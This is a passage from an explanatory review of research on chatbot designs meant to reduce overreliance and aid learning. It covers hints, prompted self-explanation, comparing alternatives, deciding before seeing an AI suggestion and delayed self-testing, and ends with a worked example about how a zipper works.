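Only the advantage of guided hints on the puzzle remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The self-explanation group's higher score on the concept (uncorrected p of about 0.024) would have been significant if the researchers had made only that comparison. They report no clear test of the difference between the ratings of 4.65 and 4.32. They describe the self-explanation group as both well calibrated and underconfident, but the figures can't show which is right, because participants gave a rating out of 5 and didn't predict their score out of 3.

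The result for hints is stronger, but the hints may not fully explain it, because all three redesigned chatbots also gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and could produce summaries and quizzes. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so it can't show that hints taught people more than working alone. In the Turkish study, students with the hint-giving tutor learned about as much as students without AI.

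A chatbot that asks users for an explanation doesn't always make them recall anything. One participant scrolled up to check the chatbot's answer, and others didn't realise they were supposed to reply. A tool that hid its answer before asking would test memory better.

People can also discover that they understand something less well than they thought without changing their behavior. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 80 students to explain step by step how ChatGPT works. Afterwards, the students rated their own understanding lower, but they were no less likely to say they would submit ChatGPT's text as part of an assignment. Because the study was about understanding ChatGPT itself, it doesn't show how students would react to finding a gap in their understanding of their coursework.

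### Comparison: weighing alternatives

A chatbot usually gives one answer, so the user doesn't have to compare it with others. The contrasting-views chatbot in Deep3 was designed to bring back this comparison. Its users scored about a point higher on the puzzle than users of the ordinary chatbot. The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but it was not significant after correction. On average, people answered only 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 quizzes the chatbot offered per task, so many of them avoided the comparison.

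A tool can also compare its answer with the mistake a user is likely to make. For the zipper, it might explain why the teeth interlock instead of just pressing against each other. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buçinca and others in which such explanations improved people's decision-making skills. Another option is to show arguments for and against an answer. Palod and colleagues' study of false trust gives this some support, though its groups were small.

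People can do the comparing themselves if they start work before using AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people documents about a local pollution dispute, some of them unreliable or irrelevant. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay recommending a decision. Depending on their group, they could use an LLM during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

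| Average essay score | LLM at the start | LLM throughout | LLM at the end | No LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People with 10 minutes did better if they had the LLM from the start than if they got it at the end, while those with 30 minutes did better if they got it at the end. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no two 30-minute groups differed significantly, so the advantage of starting without the LLM is only a trend.

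Getting the LLM at the end more clearly helped people write balanced essays. Among people with 30 minutes, those who used it late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. A person who has read the documents and formed a view may be able to use an LLM to find what she has missed. People who had the LLM throughout remembered less about the documents than people who worked without it. Both groups rated their own critical thinking nearly the same, so people who use an LLM throughout may not notice that they are taking in less.

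### Doubt: deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs aim to improve judgment, whether or not people learn anything. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people think about it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong.

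In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

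Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such designs made people more inclined to follow a machine. People who decide first have an answer to compare with the AI's, but they still need a way to tell which is right.

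A question may help a reader more if it points to a possible flaw. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Eleftheriou and colleagues describe, people became better at spotting faulty reasoning when an AI phrased its explanation as a question. Suppose a website claims that a zipper stays closed because the slider squeezes the teeth tight. An AI could say that this is wrong, or it could leave the reader to find the flaw herself by asking, "If the slider holds the teeth together, what holds the ones it has already passed?"

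But the AI has to locate the problem before it can ask a useful question. A chatbot that is wrong about the slider may ask nothing, or lead the reader towards the same mistake. Not every question prompts useful thought, either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions about a user's reasoning from questions about what the user wants, such as how long the answer should be. Eleftheriou and colleagues also cite evidence that questions can make students more engaged without teaching them more.

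Making answers easier to check may work better than slowing people down. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also describes a study in which partial AI solutions helped people reject wrong answers, but complete solutions helped more. Tools for learning and tools for deciding may therefore need different designs. An accountant checking a calculation needs to see every step, while a student learning algebra benefits from having to work some of them out.

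### What the extra effort costs

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average, so giving everyone these designs might be most helpful to those who already think carefully.

People do not always dislike added effort. Eleftheriou and colleagues found no reliable differences between the four chatbots in workload, trust or user experience, although with about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. They also report that among people given guided hints, more interaction with the chatbot was associated with less frustration. The correlation was −0.32, but for a group that size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.13, so there may be no link.

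Users can also avoid the work. A student who dislikes being quizzed can ignore the quiz or open an ordinary chatbot. Eleftheriou and colleagues expect many students to stay with the general tools they already use. A teacher can require a first attempt, as most instructors did in the trial at 19 universities, but this is hard to enforce at home.

Some difficulties take time without prompting useful thinking. If someone checks her phone during a 30-second delay, the delay helps her no more than a hard-to-read font would. Even useful work can come at the wrong time, as it did for the participants in Zhi and colleagues' study who had only 10 minutes.

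### The zipper question with and without the extra steps

In the ordinary version, the student reads the chatbot's explanation and closes the window without having to recall or work out anything.

In a redesigned version, the chatbot first asks how she thinks a zipper works. She writes that the slider squeezes the teeth until they stick. As a hint, the chatbot points out that two separate rows go into the slider and one joined row comes out, and asks what shape the channel inside must be. She works out that it is Y-shaped. The chatbot then shows the full explanation, including the gaps that the teeth drop into.

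Two days later, the chatbot asks her to explain from memory how a zipper works and to say why a jacket with a worn slider keeps coming open. She remembers the channel but forgets the gaps between the teeth, so the chatbot shows her that part again.

| Step | Evidence for it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Giebl's experiments on searching, and Akgun and Toker's with ChatGPT | The tests came soon afterwards, and beginners may gain little |
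| Hint | The Deep3 puzzle, and Giebl's experiments with letters as hints | A hint about a mechanism differs from the first letter of a word |
| Full explanation | Research on worked examples and on feedback after failed recall | People who already know the subject may not need every step |
| Self-test after two days | Roediger and Karpicke's experiments on recall, and Akgun and Toker's seven-week study | Students may ignore the reminder |

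The self-test has the best support because researchers have measured its benefit after days or weeks and with many kinds of material. None of these experiments compared the whole sequence with an ordinary answer. To find out which steps are worth keeping, researchers could randomly assign people to groups, leave out a different step for each group, and ask everyone to explain how a zipper works a month later.

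The redesigned version might take her five minutes instead of half a minute. She therefore needs a way to skip to the answer when her jacket is stuck, but she could also use it when she is supposed to be studying.
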